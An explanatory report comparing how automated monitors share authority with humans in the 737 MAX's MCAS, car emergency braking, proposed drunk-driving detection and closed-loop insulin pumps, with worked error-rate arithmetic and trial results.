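In Boeing's defence, its assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and it used the same ones for all its models. The crew on the flight from Denpasar also landed safely with the same fault, which proves that pilots could survive it, but not that Boeing could rely on them to do so. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. It recommended that manufacturers assess how pilots react to a failure when every alert it would set off is active, and that the FAA develop standards for displays that make the most urgent action clear.

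### The redesign, fault by fault

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020. Boeing's *737 Updates* describes four features of the revised system.

| Feature of the revised system | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| Computers compare both sensors before MCAS activates | One wrong reading could trigger it |
| MCAS activates only once | Nose-down movements could repeat and add up |
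| MCAS never moves the stabiliser further than the column can counteract | The pilots could run out of strength or column travel |
| The pilots can override it at any time | An override could fail to last, because MCAS restarted after five seconds |

The change in the last row is smaller than it sounds. Pilots could always interrupt the original MCAS with the trim switches or stop it with the cutout switches, so they formally had final authority. But they had to keep asserting it, and they had to know which switches to use. Now that MCAS is limited in how often and how strongly it can act, pulling back on the column is enough, and pilots tend to do that anyway when the nose drops.

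The sensor comparison should prevent most false interventions, and the other limits reduce the harm from any that still occur. According to AIN's *Boeing Details 737 Max Updates* (2019), Boeing said it knew of no failure that would cause the revised MCAS to activate repeatedly. Even if Boeing had overlooked one, the limit on strength would still help. These changes bring MCAS closer to the F-16 system, whose designers ranked "do no harm" above preventing collisions.

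### How many sensors a monitor needs

A monitor with one sensor cannot distinguish a real danger from a broken instrument. With two, it can detect a disagreement but cannot determine from the readings alone which sensor is right, so the safe response is usually to do nothing. With three, it can use the majority reading.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor gives a dangerously high reading on one flight in 100,000, so p = 0.00001. With one sensor, a false activation is possible on one flight in 100,000. If the monitor needs two sensors to agree and they fail independently, the chance falls to

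p² = 1 in 10 billion

But either sensor can now disable the monitor, which happens with a probability of about 2p, or on one flight in 50,000. This is a good tradeoff for MCAS because airline pilots rarely reach the steep angles Boeing designed it for, so losing it for one flight matters far less than a false activation.

This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, but ice, a maintenance error or a flock of birds can affect both at once. If just 1% of sensor failures have a cause that produces the same error in the other sensor, the chance of a false activation is about 0.01 × p, or 1 in 10 million. That is 100 times lower than with a single sensor, but 1,000 times higher than if the failures were independent.

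European regulators therefore wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data as a condition of the MAX's return, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits*. Boeing's solution uses five software checks on the two existing vanes instead of adding a third. The checks are based on how a working vane behaves, and Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) gives examples. At liftoff, the vane should swing briefly to a high angle, and its reading should fall to near zero once the aircraft has built up speed. A vane that hits a bird may jump to a very high angle and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice. If a check fails, the software blocks the reading or substitutes a default value, and alerts the pilots to the faulty vane.

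As described, the checks should have caught both faulty sensors. The Lion Air sensor was off by 21 degrees, so it could not have settled near zero, and the damage to the Ethiopian sensor fits the bird-strike check. Boeing's engineers also searched several million flight records and say that the checks would have caught every sensor failure they found. This result is impressive because the failures were real, not simulated. But the same engineers designed the checks, and past records can't include a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet.

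The upgrade includes a switch that silences the stick shaker. Canada's regulator had demanded the switch because the shaker's noise and vibration made it harder to fly safely. The FAA certified the largest MAX, the 737 MAX 10, with the new sensor system on 20 October 2026. According to Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026), this triggered the deadline for existing MAX aircraft, which must have the changes by October 2029. Boeing must pay for them under a provision described in Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*.

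### Hard limits or pilot authority

Aircraft designers have long disagreed about whether a computer should ever be able to overrule the pilot. Airbus has built hard limits into its airliners since the A320 of the 1980s. In normal operation, the flight computers prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft, banking it beyond 67 degrees or pulling more than about 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the stick. On Boeing's 777 and 787, computers make the controls heavier near such limits, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed them.

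Hard limits are most useful when a pilot has no time to fly carefully. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will hold the aircraft close to the steepest angle the wing can reach without stalling. Without those limits, the pilot has to find that angle by feel, and pulling slightly too hard can cause a stall.

A flight near Bilbao in November 2014 showed that this design can still intervene wrongly when two of the three sensors fail in the same way. Two angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in similar positions during the climb. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was working, because it disagreed with the other two. They then lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not about to happen, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. The crew later disabled the protection by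 switching off some of the air-data computers, and landed safely in Munich.

Supporters of pilot authority argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency. A pilot might accept damage to the aircraft to avoid a collision, or might see that a computer is acting on bad data. They conclude that someone on board needs the power to exceed any limit the designers chose.

But pilots can also override a machine that is right. In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop slowed too much as it approached Buffalo, New York, and its stick shaker warned of a stall. The captain pulled back on the control column, which made the stall worse. A device called a stick pusher moved the column forward to lower the nose, but the captain overpowered it. All 49 people on board and one on the ground died.

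Supporters of pilot authority can cite MCAS as an example of what happens when software acts on a false reading and the crew can't easily stop it. Supporters of hard limits can reply that no careful designer would have given such power to a system with one sensor. Since the redesign, the MAX has clearly belonged to the pilot-authority tradition, which suits MCAS because little harm results if it fails to activate. Stall protection is a harder case because the machine may detect a danger that the pilots have not recognised.

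Airbus's design partly avoids the choice. If the computers detect that their data are unreliable, they drop some of the hard limits and give the pilot more authority. This happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the A330's airspeed probes over the Atlantic. The pilots stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The NTSB compares that crew's situation with those of the two MAX crews. A series of failure messages had made it hard to work out what was wrong just as the pilots had to take over.

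## Cars that brake for the driver or detect a drunk one

The United States wants two closed-loop monitors in every new car. Unlike the monitors in the F-16 and the 737 MAX, which work alongside trained pilots, these will work alongside anyone with a driving licence. One, automatic emergency braking (AEB), monitors the road ahead, and most new cars already have some form of it. The other would check whether the driver is drunk and, if so, stop or limit the car. Congress ordered it in 2021, but no car on sale can yet do this reliably without the driver's help.

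### When the car brakes

An AEB system uses sensors, usually a camera, a radar or both, to measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing. From these it calculates

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 rule that requires these systems, describes three responses. The car first warns the driver, then applies the brakes if the driver does nothing, or adds force if the driver brakes too gently. Manufacturers choose the time to collision at which each response begins. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v and slowing at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so to avoid a collision it must start braking while the time to collision is at least v/2a.

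The table assumes a dry road, braking at 0.8 g, and a driver who could avoid the obstacle by steering six feet sideways at 0.5 g.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Last moment to brake | Last moment to swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 37 ft | 0.8 seconds before impact | 0.9 seconds |
| 60 mph | 149 ft | 1.7 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 90 mph | 335 ft | 2.5 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

At 30 mph the computer can wait until the driver has no way out, much as the F-16's system does, and still stop in time. At 90 mph it has to brake more than a second and a half before the driver runs out of room to swerve. A driver about to change lanes would see that as a false intervention. If the computer waits until it is sure the driver won't swerve, it can only slow the car before the crash. Braking for pedestrians is harder still, because someone walking towards the kerb can stop or step out within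 a second.

### Crashes with and without the system

The largest American study of these systems is PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025). PARTS is a partnership between NHTSA and carmakers, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation does the analysis. Nine manufacturers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles. MITRE matched these with police reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million that had been in crashes.

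Police reports don't show how much each car was driven, so the study compares how often cars hit the vehicle in front, which AEB should prevent, with how often they were hit from behind, which it can't prevent. The number of times cars were hit from behind therefore serves as a measure of their exposure to traffic.

| | Hit the vehicle ahead | Were hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.316 |
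| Cars without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.756 |

Dividing 0.316 by 0.756 gives 0.42, which suggests a 58% reduction. But cars with AEB are newer, and newer cars tend to crash less anyway. After adjusting for model year, the driver's age, the weather and other factors, MITRE put the reduction at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48 to 50%. The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023. Carmakers have an interest in the result, but it agrees with an estimate of 50% from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

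A follow-up, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), found that rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries fell by 55%, while fatal or serious ones fell by 42%. The first study found AEB less effective on roads with low speed limits, so speed may not fully explain the smaller effect on the worst crashes. The systems were also less effective in the dark, on wet roads and in full-size pickups.

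For pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, the measured reduction was 9%, with an interval of 3 to 14%. The raw counts showed a 26% reduction, but most of it disappeared after adjustment. IIHS had estimated 25 to 27%. Both groups were careful and both found a benefit, but their estimates differ by a factor of nearly three, so its size is unsettled.

The study recorded which systems each car was built with, but not whether they were on when it crashed. The figures therefore describe the effect of installing AEB, including in cars whose drivers had turned it off. This makes them more useful for judging a mandate than the F-16's predicted 98%, which assumes that pilots leave the system on.

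### Braking for nothing

A car that brakes hard when nothing is in front of it may be hit from behind. Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles* describes an investigation into about 250,000 Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Drivers don't report every incident, so the complaints give a minimum count rather than the rate of false braking.

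False braking could also distort the PARTS result. The study treats crashes in which a car is hit from behind as a measure of its exposure to traffic, so if AEB causes some of those crashes, the system will look more effective than it is. The effect is probably modest. Correcting for a hypothetical 5% increase in these crashes would raise the ratio from 0.51 to 0.54 (0.51 × 1.05) and lower the estimated reduction from 49% to 46%.

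The 2024 rule includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. Both situations have caused sensor errors in the past, but two track tests can't represent the variety of ordinary driving.

### The braking rule and its proposed delay

In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to make low-speed AEB standard by September 2022, and about 90% of new light vehicles built that year had AEB. The rule therefore matters more for setting how well AEB must work than for putting it into cars. The voluntary promise covered speeds up to 25 mph, but most deaths and injuries happen at higher speeds. The rule requires systems to operate at up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead. For pedestrians, they must operate at up to 45 mph (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech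 in New Cars*). Cars must also avoid pedestrians in the dark, when 77% of pedestrian deaths occur. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year.

Large manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031. Its announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the extension is not final. The agency must first take public comments, including data on false braking. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts the change, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins. A court challenge to the rule is on hold in the meantime.

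NHTSA extended the deadline because the technology has improved less than the agency expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and says it is odd that the same department is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. The test results support giving engineers more time, since a system that brakes harder and earlier without recognising obstacles better would brake unnecessarily more often. But most pedestrian deaths happen in the conditions where current systems fail, so the delay postpones the part of the rule that would add the most protection.

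### Sensors for drunk drivers

A drunk-driving monitor has to assess the driver, whereas AEB measures the likely result of a driver's mistake. Under the 2021 law, the system can monitor how someone drives to identify possible impairment, detect a blood alcohol concentration at or above the legal limit (0.08 grams per decilitre in nearly every state), or do both. It must then "prevent or limit" the car's operation, and it must work without any action by the driver.

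NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress from February, describes the candidate sensors.

| Sensor | What it measures | When it is most useful | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breath | Alcohol in exhaled air | Before the car moves | Current test versions need the driver to direct a breath at the sensor |
| Touch | Alcohol in the tissue under the skin, using light | Before the car moves | No production car has one |
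| Camera | Eye movements and facial features | Mostly while driving | Most existing systems look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness |
| Steering and other vehicle data | Swerving within the lane, for example | Only while driving | Tired or distracted drivers swerve too |

Alcohol sensors and behaviour monitors detect different things. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), an early notice asking for public comment, distinguishes driving over the legal limit from alcohol-impaired driving, which can begin below it. Even a perfect alcohol sensor would let someone drive while badly impaired at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.07%, just under the limit in most US states. Aitself perfect behaviour monitor might also stop a sober parent who has not slept for two nights, which would not clearly be a mistake, since the parent may be just as dangerous.

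The choice of sensor also limits what the car can do. Breath and touch sensors can give a result while the car is parked, when refusing to move is fairly safe. A monitor that relies on detecting swerving can't give a result until the car is in traffic, and NHTSA warns that stopping in a lane could cause serious harm. Cameras that check attention during automated driving are already common, but recognising a driver who looks away is easier than recognising one who is drunk.

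NHTSA has worked on breath and touch sensors with an industry group since 2008, and several states are testing breath sensors in official vehicles. In February the agency concluded that no available technology detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively, and that error rates near the legal limit are still too high. The agency also lacks a way to test compliance. Engineers have built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath but have not yet validated it, and they would need different tools to test a camera.

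### Sober drivers stopped for each drunk one

NHTSA's report cites an estimate of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States, or about 622 million a day. It also cites a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about 348,000 a day. On these figures, about one trip in 1,790 has a drunk driver.

Now give every car a test that is wrong 0.1% of the time, for sober and drunk drivers alike. In one day,

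sober trips blocked = 621.6 million × 0.001 ≈ 622,000

drunk trips stopped = 348,000 × 0.999 ≈ 348,000

The cars would miss only about 350 drunk trips, but 64% of the trips they blocked would be sober. Someone who makes 1,000 trips a year could expect one false refusal among them.

NHTSA says 99.9% accuracy could mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. That estimate is too low if every car has the system, because 0.1% of 227 billion is 227 million. Tens of millions would be right if only a small share of cars had it. The ratio of 1.8 to 1 is the same either way, provided those cars have a typical mix of drivers.

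Whether 1.8 to 1 is acceptable depends on what each error costs. NHTSA estimates the social cost of 2023 deaths from alcohol-impaired driving at about $165 billion. Divided across 127 million drunk trips, that is about $1,300 per trip, although the two figures come from different years and the cost estimate leaves out injuries. The last column below shows how much a false refusal could cost, on average, before the harm to sober drivers outweighed the deaths avoided.

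| Accuracy | Sober trips blocked a year | Sober trips blocked per drunk trip stopped | Break-even cost of a false refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.3 billion | 18 | $72 |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 1.8 | $730 |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 0.18 | $7,300 |

At 99.9% accuracy, the mandate looks better than it does from the raw ratio alone, because most people who can't start their car lose less than $730. At 99%, a taxi fare and an hour's lost pay would cancel the benefit. NHTSA knows of no technology whose makers claim accuracy close to 99.9%.

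A single error rate is a crude assumption. An alcohol sensor should rarely mistake someone who has drunk nothing for someone over the legal limit, so most of its errors should involve people who have had a few drinks. A camera can more easily misjudge people who have drunk nothing, since many of them have red eyes or drooping lids. The CDC figure is also uncertain. If the true number of drunk trips were three times as high, the ratio would fall to 0.6.

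A second test before blocking a trip would help if the errors were random. Two wrong readings in a row would occur on one sober trip in a million, so the cars would block about 227,000 sober trips a year instead of 227 million. But as with the 737 MAX's sensors, the same cause can spoil both readings. If one false reading in ten came from something that lasts, such as a faulty sensor or hand sanitiser on the driver's fingers, the cars would still block about 23 million sober trips a year. Many of those might involve the same drivers.

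### A warning in place of a refusal

A car that only warned the driver would misjudge just as many sober drivers, but it would only annoy them for a few seconds. Drunk drivers could ignore the warning, though. Suppose one in ten heeded it, a figure made up for illustration. The cars would then issue about 18 false warnings for each drunk trip they prevented, and the average benefit of a correct warning would be $130 instead of $1,300. Warnings would still be worthwhile if a false one did less than about $73 of harm, which is plausible.

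With a 99.9% accurate sensor, refusing to start would still do more good overall than a warning, unless a false refusal cost about $650 more than a false warning. At 99% accuracy, that threshold drops to about $65, and a warning is better for many trips. A warning therefore makes more sense unless the sensor is very accurate.

One in ten may be optimistic, since alcohol impairs the judgment a driver needs to act on the warning. As a weak comparison, PARTS found that lane-departure systems that only warned drivers cut road-departure crashes by 2%, which was not statistically significant, while those that also steered cut them by 5%. NHTSA is studying dashboard alerts for alcohol, but an alert alone would not satisfy the 2021 law, which requires the car to prevent or limit driving.

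### Lives, privacy and control of one's own car

The main argument for the mandate is the number of deaths involving drunk drivers. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes in which at least one driver was at or over 0.08, about 30% of all road deaths. The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving adds that the technology would leave sober drivers alone. It is not an ignition interlock, the device that makes convicted drunk drivers blow into a tube before the engine will start. But 12,429 is an upper limit on the deaths the mandate could prevent, because it covers only new cars and some drunk drivers would still be using older ones for many years. Even so, preventing 3% of those deaths would save more lives than the 362 that NHTSA expects the braking rule to save.

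Critics worry most about stranded drivers. Fix (2026), in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, argues that error-prone technology could leave sober people unable to drive, and the calculation above supports her at any accuracy available today. Supporters can answer that NHTSA has promised to keep false refusals low and has declined to issue a rule until the technology is ready. This addresses the average case better than the worst one, because a break-even figure of $730 means little to someone whose car won't start when they need to get to a hospital or are in a snowstorm with no phone signal.

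F-16 pilots can deal with this problem by switching the system off, but an override works badly here. Sober and drunk drivers would both press the button, and a car that has mistaken a sober driver for a drunk one cannot tell them apart. The monitor therefore works only if the machine has final authority over the driver. The words "or limit" allow a compromise, such as letting the car travel a short distance at low speed, though a slow car on a fast road is also dangerous.

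Other opponents object to the surveillance. Some of the fear is misplaced. The law describes a decision made inside the car, and *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both reject social media claims that the government would be able to switch off cars remotely from 2027. But the law's definition of the technology doesn't cover what happens to the readings afterwards, and insurers, employers and the police would all have reasons to want them. NHTSA lists privacy and cybersecurity among the problems it still has to solve.

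Privacy depends heavily on the choice of sensor. A touch sensor needs to produce only one result, which the car could delete once the engine starts. A camera that checks for drunkenness has to record the driver's face and eyes throughout the trip, and could reveal illness, distress or who was driving. Automatic emergency braking raises few of these concerns because its sensors point outwards. Requiring cars to process readings on board and then erase them would address many of these concerns, but drivers would have to trust manufacturers to comply.

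The remaining issue is consent. Drivers get ignition interlocks after a conviction, but this monitor would test everyone without any reason to suspect them, and buyers of new cars could not decline it. Defenders can reply that nobody has a right to drive drunk, so an accurate monitor takes away no freedom the law had granted, and that the people drunk drivers hit never consented to the risk. This reply is strong when the driver is drunk, but much weaker when the car stops a sober driver by mistake.

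### Attempts to repeal the mandate

Congress wanted a final rule by November 2024 and allowed an extension of up to three years. NHTSA's only formal step so far has been the request for comments in January 2024, which drew more than 3,000 responses. Dingell and Lujan (2025), in *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*, pressed the agency's new head to carry out the law, but the February 2026 report gave no date for a rule. Meanwhile, IIHS plans to make features that address risky behaviour such as drunk driving part of the criteria for its top safety award by 2030, which would encourage carmakers to install them but not require it.

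Opponents in Congress have tried to end the mandate. In January 2026 the House of Representatives rejected an effort to block its funding, according to *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired* in The Dallas Express. McGreevy (2026) reports in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'* that by July Representative Scott Perry was promoting the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, which would repeal the mandate on grounds of privacy and cost. The mandate was still law in late October, when Fix noted that NHTSA had issued no regulations. The longest extension the law allows runs out in November 2027.

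## Insulin pumps that share dosing with the patient

Automated insulin delivery, a treatment for type 1 diabetes, divides dosing decisions between a machine and the patient, whereas a car that refuses to start for a drunk driver gives the driver no part in the decision. The machine adjusts a background dose of insulin every few minutes, while the patient announces meals and can usually order extra doses. This makes it a hybrid, and it has better evidence from randomised trials than most hybrids.

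People with type 1 diabetes don't make insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. A severe shortage can cause ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids, within a day. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that the person may become confused or pass out. Doctors aim to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L) and call the share of time a patient spends in that range "time in range". Levels below 54 mg/dL are dangerous.

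### Why meals stay with the patient

The system has three parts. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, usually every five minutes. An algorithm on the pump or a phone calculates a dose from the readings. The pump delivers fast-acting insulin through a thin tube under the skin. It gives background insulin in a steady trickle and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals and high readings.

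In most systems, patients estimate the grams of carbohydrate in a meal and enter the number before eating. They also tell the system when they plan to exercise, replace the sensor and tubing, and eat sugar when their glucose falls too low.

The patient still tells the pump about meals because food acts faster than insulin and the patient knows about a meal before eating it. Bread or juice can raise glucose within minutes, while insulin from a pump takes about an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours. An algorithm that waits for glucose to rise therefore responds late. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of algorithms that handle unannounced meals and found that detection typically took 25 to 40 minutes.

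Control engineers call the use of such advance knowledge feedforward. The outdoor thermostat in ASHRAE's handbook also uses feedforward when it sends a building more heat before the rooms have cooled. In the pump, feedforward from the patient covers fast changes that the patient can foresee, and feedback from the sensor covers slow ones, including those during sleep.

### One control step

Control-IQ, the algorithm in a widely used pump from Tandem Diabetes Care, predicts glucose levels 30 minutes ahead. diaTribe, a diabetes news site, lists the algorithm's responses.

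| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Above 180 | Gives a correction bolus, at most once an hour |
| 160 to 180 | Raises the background dose |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps to the patient's programmed settings |
| 70 to 112.5 | Lowers the background dose |
| Below 70 | Stops the background dose |

The correction is about 60% of the dose that would bring glucose down to 110. According to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Impact of Treatment Values on Control-IQ Technology*, the pump can still deliver a bolus while the algorithm is lowering the background dose, so the patient can be adding insulin while the algorithm is reducing it.

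The arithmetic is easier to follow in OpenAPS, a system that patients built and published. OpenAPS describes its original algorithm as the same simple calculation that a patient or a pump's bolus calculator would make. Leaving out recent trends and food, it is

expected glucose = current glucose − (active insulin × sensitivity)

insulin required = (expected glucose − target) ÷ sensitivity

Active insulin is the part of earlier doses that has not yet acted, and sensitivity is how far one unit lowers glucose. Suppose glucose is 220 mg/dL, the target is 110, one unit lowers glucose by 40, and one unit is still active. The active unit should lower glucose to 220 − 40 = 180, so the patient needs (180 − 110) ÷ 40 = 1.75 more units. If the algorithm ignored active insulin, it would keep ordering much the same correction every five minutes.

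The pump doesn't give all 1.75 units at once. AAPS, an Android app that runs the OpenAPS algorithm, limits each small automatic bolus to the lowest of three amounts. In this example they might be:

- 30 minutes' worth of background insulin, or 0.5 units at a rate of one unit per hour
- half the insulin required, or about 0.9 units
- the room left under a cap on active insulin, or 6 units if the cap is 7

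The pump gives 0.5 units, and the algorithm recalculates when the next reading arrives.

Low glucose is harder to correct. In an example from OpenAPS's *Understanding the determine-basal logic*, the algorithm predicts a glucose of 95 against a target of 115. Correcting this would take an insulin rate of minus 1.15 units per hour for half an hour. A pump can't remove insulin from the body, so the algorithm stops delivery and waits. Only the patient can act to raise glucose quickly, which requires eating.

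### A meal announced and a meal forgotten

A hypothetical patient has a steady glucose of 110 mg/dL and eats 60 grams of carbohydrate. For this patient, one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate or lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. The meal therefore needs 6 units, and without them it would raise glucose by 240 mg/dL.

Suppose the body absorbs 45% of the food in the first hour, 80% by the end of the second, 95% by the end of the third and all of it by the fourth. A dose of insulin has done 25%, 55%, 80%, 95% and 100% of its work after one, two, three, four and five hours. Then

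glucose = 110 + 240 × (share of food absorbed) − 40 × (units of insulin that have acted)

If the patient announces the meal at the first bite, the pump gives all 6 units at once. If the patient forgets, the pump follows a rule like Control-IQ's. Starting half an hour after the meal, it gives an hourly dose equal to 60% of the correction needed after allowing for insulin that is still active. These doses are 1.6, 1.9, 1.3 and 0.7 units.

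| Hours after eating | Glucose, meal announced | Glucose, meal forgotten | Automatic boluses so far, meal forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158 | 212 | 1.6 units |
| 2 | 170 | 269 | 3.5 units |
| 3 | 146 | 259 | 4.8 units |
| 4 | 122 | 218 | 5.5 units |
| 5 | 110 | 174 | 5.5 units |

The algorithm eventually gives 5.5 of the 6 units needed, but the patient still spends about four hours above 180. A real pump would also raise the background dose, which would shorten that time somewhat. A more aggressive algorithm would do better too, but no dose given at 30 minutes can undo the rise that has already happened.

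A patient who remembers the meal after two hours can make things worse by taking the full 6 units. The pump has already given 3.5 units by then, so the total is 9.5, or 3.5 too many. That excess is enough to lower glucose by a further 140 mg/dL from a starting level of 110. The pump would stop the background dose of one unit per hour, but it would take three and a half hours to offset the excess this way, and the patient would need sugar long before that. Announcing a meal and then not eating it is even more dangerous, because all 6 units are surplus.

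An algorithm can add to a dose that was too small, but it can do little about one that was too large. Designers therefore let it give only 60% of a correction, or half of the insulin required, at a time.

### Trials with meal announcements

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) tested Control-IQ in 168 people aged 14 to 71 for six months. They gave 112 people the automated system and the other 56 a pump and a glucose sensor without the algorithm. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% in the automated group and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. Time below 54 mg/dL was short in both groups, at 0.29% of the day with automation and 0.35% without it. No one had a severe hypoglycaemic episode, but one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis.

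The benefit was largest at night, when patients were not eating. At 5 a.m. the median time in range was 89% with automation and 62% without. During the day the averages were 70% and 59%. This pattern would be expected because food raises glucose faster than insulin lowers it, although the algorithm also aims for a lower glucose level late in the night.

All 168 participants completed the trial, which makes the result unusually reliable. But most of those who reported their income lived in households that earned at least $100,000 a year. NHS's *Randomized Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Children with Type 1 Diabetes* summarises a similar trial in 101 children, which also found a gain of 2.6 hours a day.

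A newer device, the iLet or "bionic pancreas", requires much less input from patients. They enter only their body weight at the start. At meals, they report whether the amount of carbohydrate is usual, more than usual or less than usual for their breakfast, lunch or dinner. The device calculates every dose and has final authority over it. A patient who disagrees can't change the dose, but can shift the glucose target slightly, misreport a meal or take the pump off.

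*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) compared the device with usual care in 326 people aged 6 to 79 over 13 weeks. Time in the target glucose range rose from 51% to 65% with the device and from 51% to 54% with usual care. The adjusted difference was again 11 percentage points, even though 30% of the usual-care group already had a hybrid system. Rough estimates of meal size from the patient therefore seem to be enough for a large improvement.

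The evidence on dangerously low blood sugar is less reassuring. Median time below 54 mg/dL was 0.3% with the device and 0.2% with usual care, not a significant difference. The 219 people with the device had 10 severe hypoglycaemic episodes, and the 107 without it had three. At the usual-care rate, the device group would have had about six. With so few events, the trial can't show whether the device raised the risk.

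### Trials without meal announcements

Several groups have now tested systems without requiring patients to announce meals. In *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) had adults use an open-source system with meal announcements for 12 weeks, then assigned 73 of them to either stop or continue announcing meals for another 12 weeks. At the end, time in range was 66% without announcements and 69% with them. The adjusted difference was a loss of 2.2 points without announcements, or about half an hour a day. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 1.7, so the trial can't rule out a loss of an hour and a half a day.

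A small trial of another algorithm, MiniMed Vivera, found a larger drop in time in range when patients stopped announcing meals. Bellini (2026) reports in *Diabetes Dialogue* that 24 adults spent three weeks announcing every meal, three weeks announcing none, and three weeks announcing when they liked. Their time in range was 82.3%, 73.8% and 76.7%, respectively. They spent about two fewer hours a day in range with no announcements than with every meal announced, although time below 54 mg/dL stayed between 0.2% and 0.3% throughout. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so something else that changed over the nine weeks could have affected the result.

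The Vivera participants had managed their diabetes very well before the trial. Careful announcements probably help more than careless ones, so these people had more to lose by stopping. The result of FCL@Home, a 12-day randomised trial, is consistent with this. Full automation raised time in range by 6 percentage points over the participants' usual care, and by about 13 points among those with the highest average glucose at the start, according to *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?*, a summary from the Canadian diabetes research group BETTER. Most of the improvement came at night.

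Exercise was harder to automate. In FCL@Home, 16 of the 82 supervised exercise sessions stopped because the participant's glucose fell low enough to need sugar, though it never fell below 54 mg/dL. Muscles use more glucose during exercise, and insulin that the pump delivered an hour earlier is still acting, so it still helps if the patient tells the pump about exercise in advance.

False meal detections carry a similar danger. The algorithms that Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed detected a median of 88% of meals, and a median of 93% of their detections were correct. For someone who eats three meals a day, an algorithm that matched both medians would miss about 11 meals a month and detect about six that never happened. A missed meal leads to a few hours of high glucose. A false detection is more dangerous than a missed meal if the algorithm responds with a full meal dose, because it can't take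 the insulin back. Many of the studies were simulations, so the real rates may differ.

In January 2026, European regulators approved an algorithm for use without carbohydrate counting or meal boluses. The British company CamDiab and its partner mylife have since launched it as CamAPS Liberty, according to Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature within CamAPS FX*. In *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents with type 1 diabetes*, teenagers using an earlier system from the same company could influence dosing by pressing "Boost" or "Ease Off", which made the algorithm deliver insulin more or less aggressively. The researchers told them not to do this routinely.

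People disagree about when such a system counts as fully closed-loop. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes an October 2026 proposal from the charity Breakthrough T1D that judges systems by results. Even the lowest class must work without requiring users to announce meals or activity, limit time below 54 mg/dL to less than 1%, and keep glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL more than half the time. The last requirement is roughly equal to 70% of the time in the usual, wider range, so Vivera's 73.8% might pass and the 66% in the trial by Wilkinson and colleagues probably would not.

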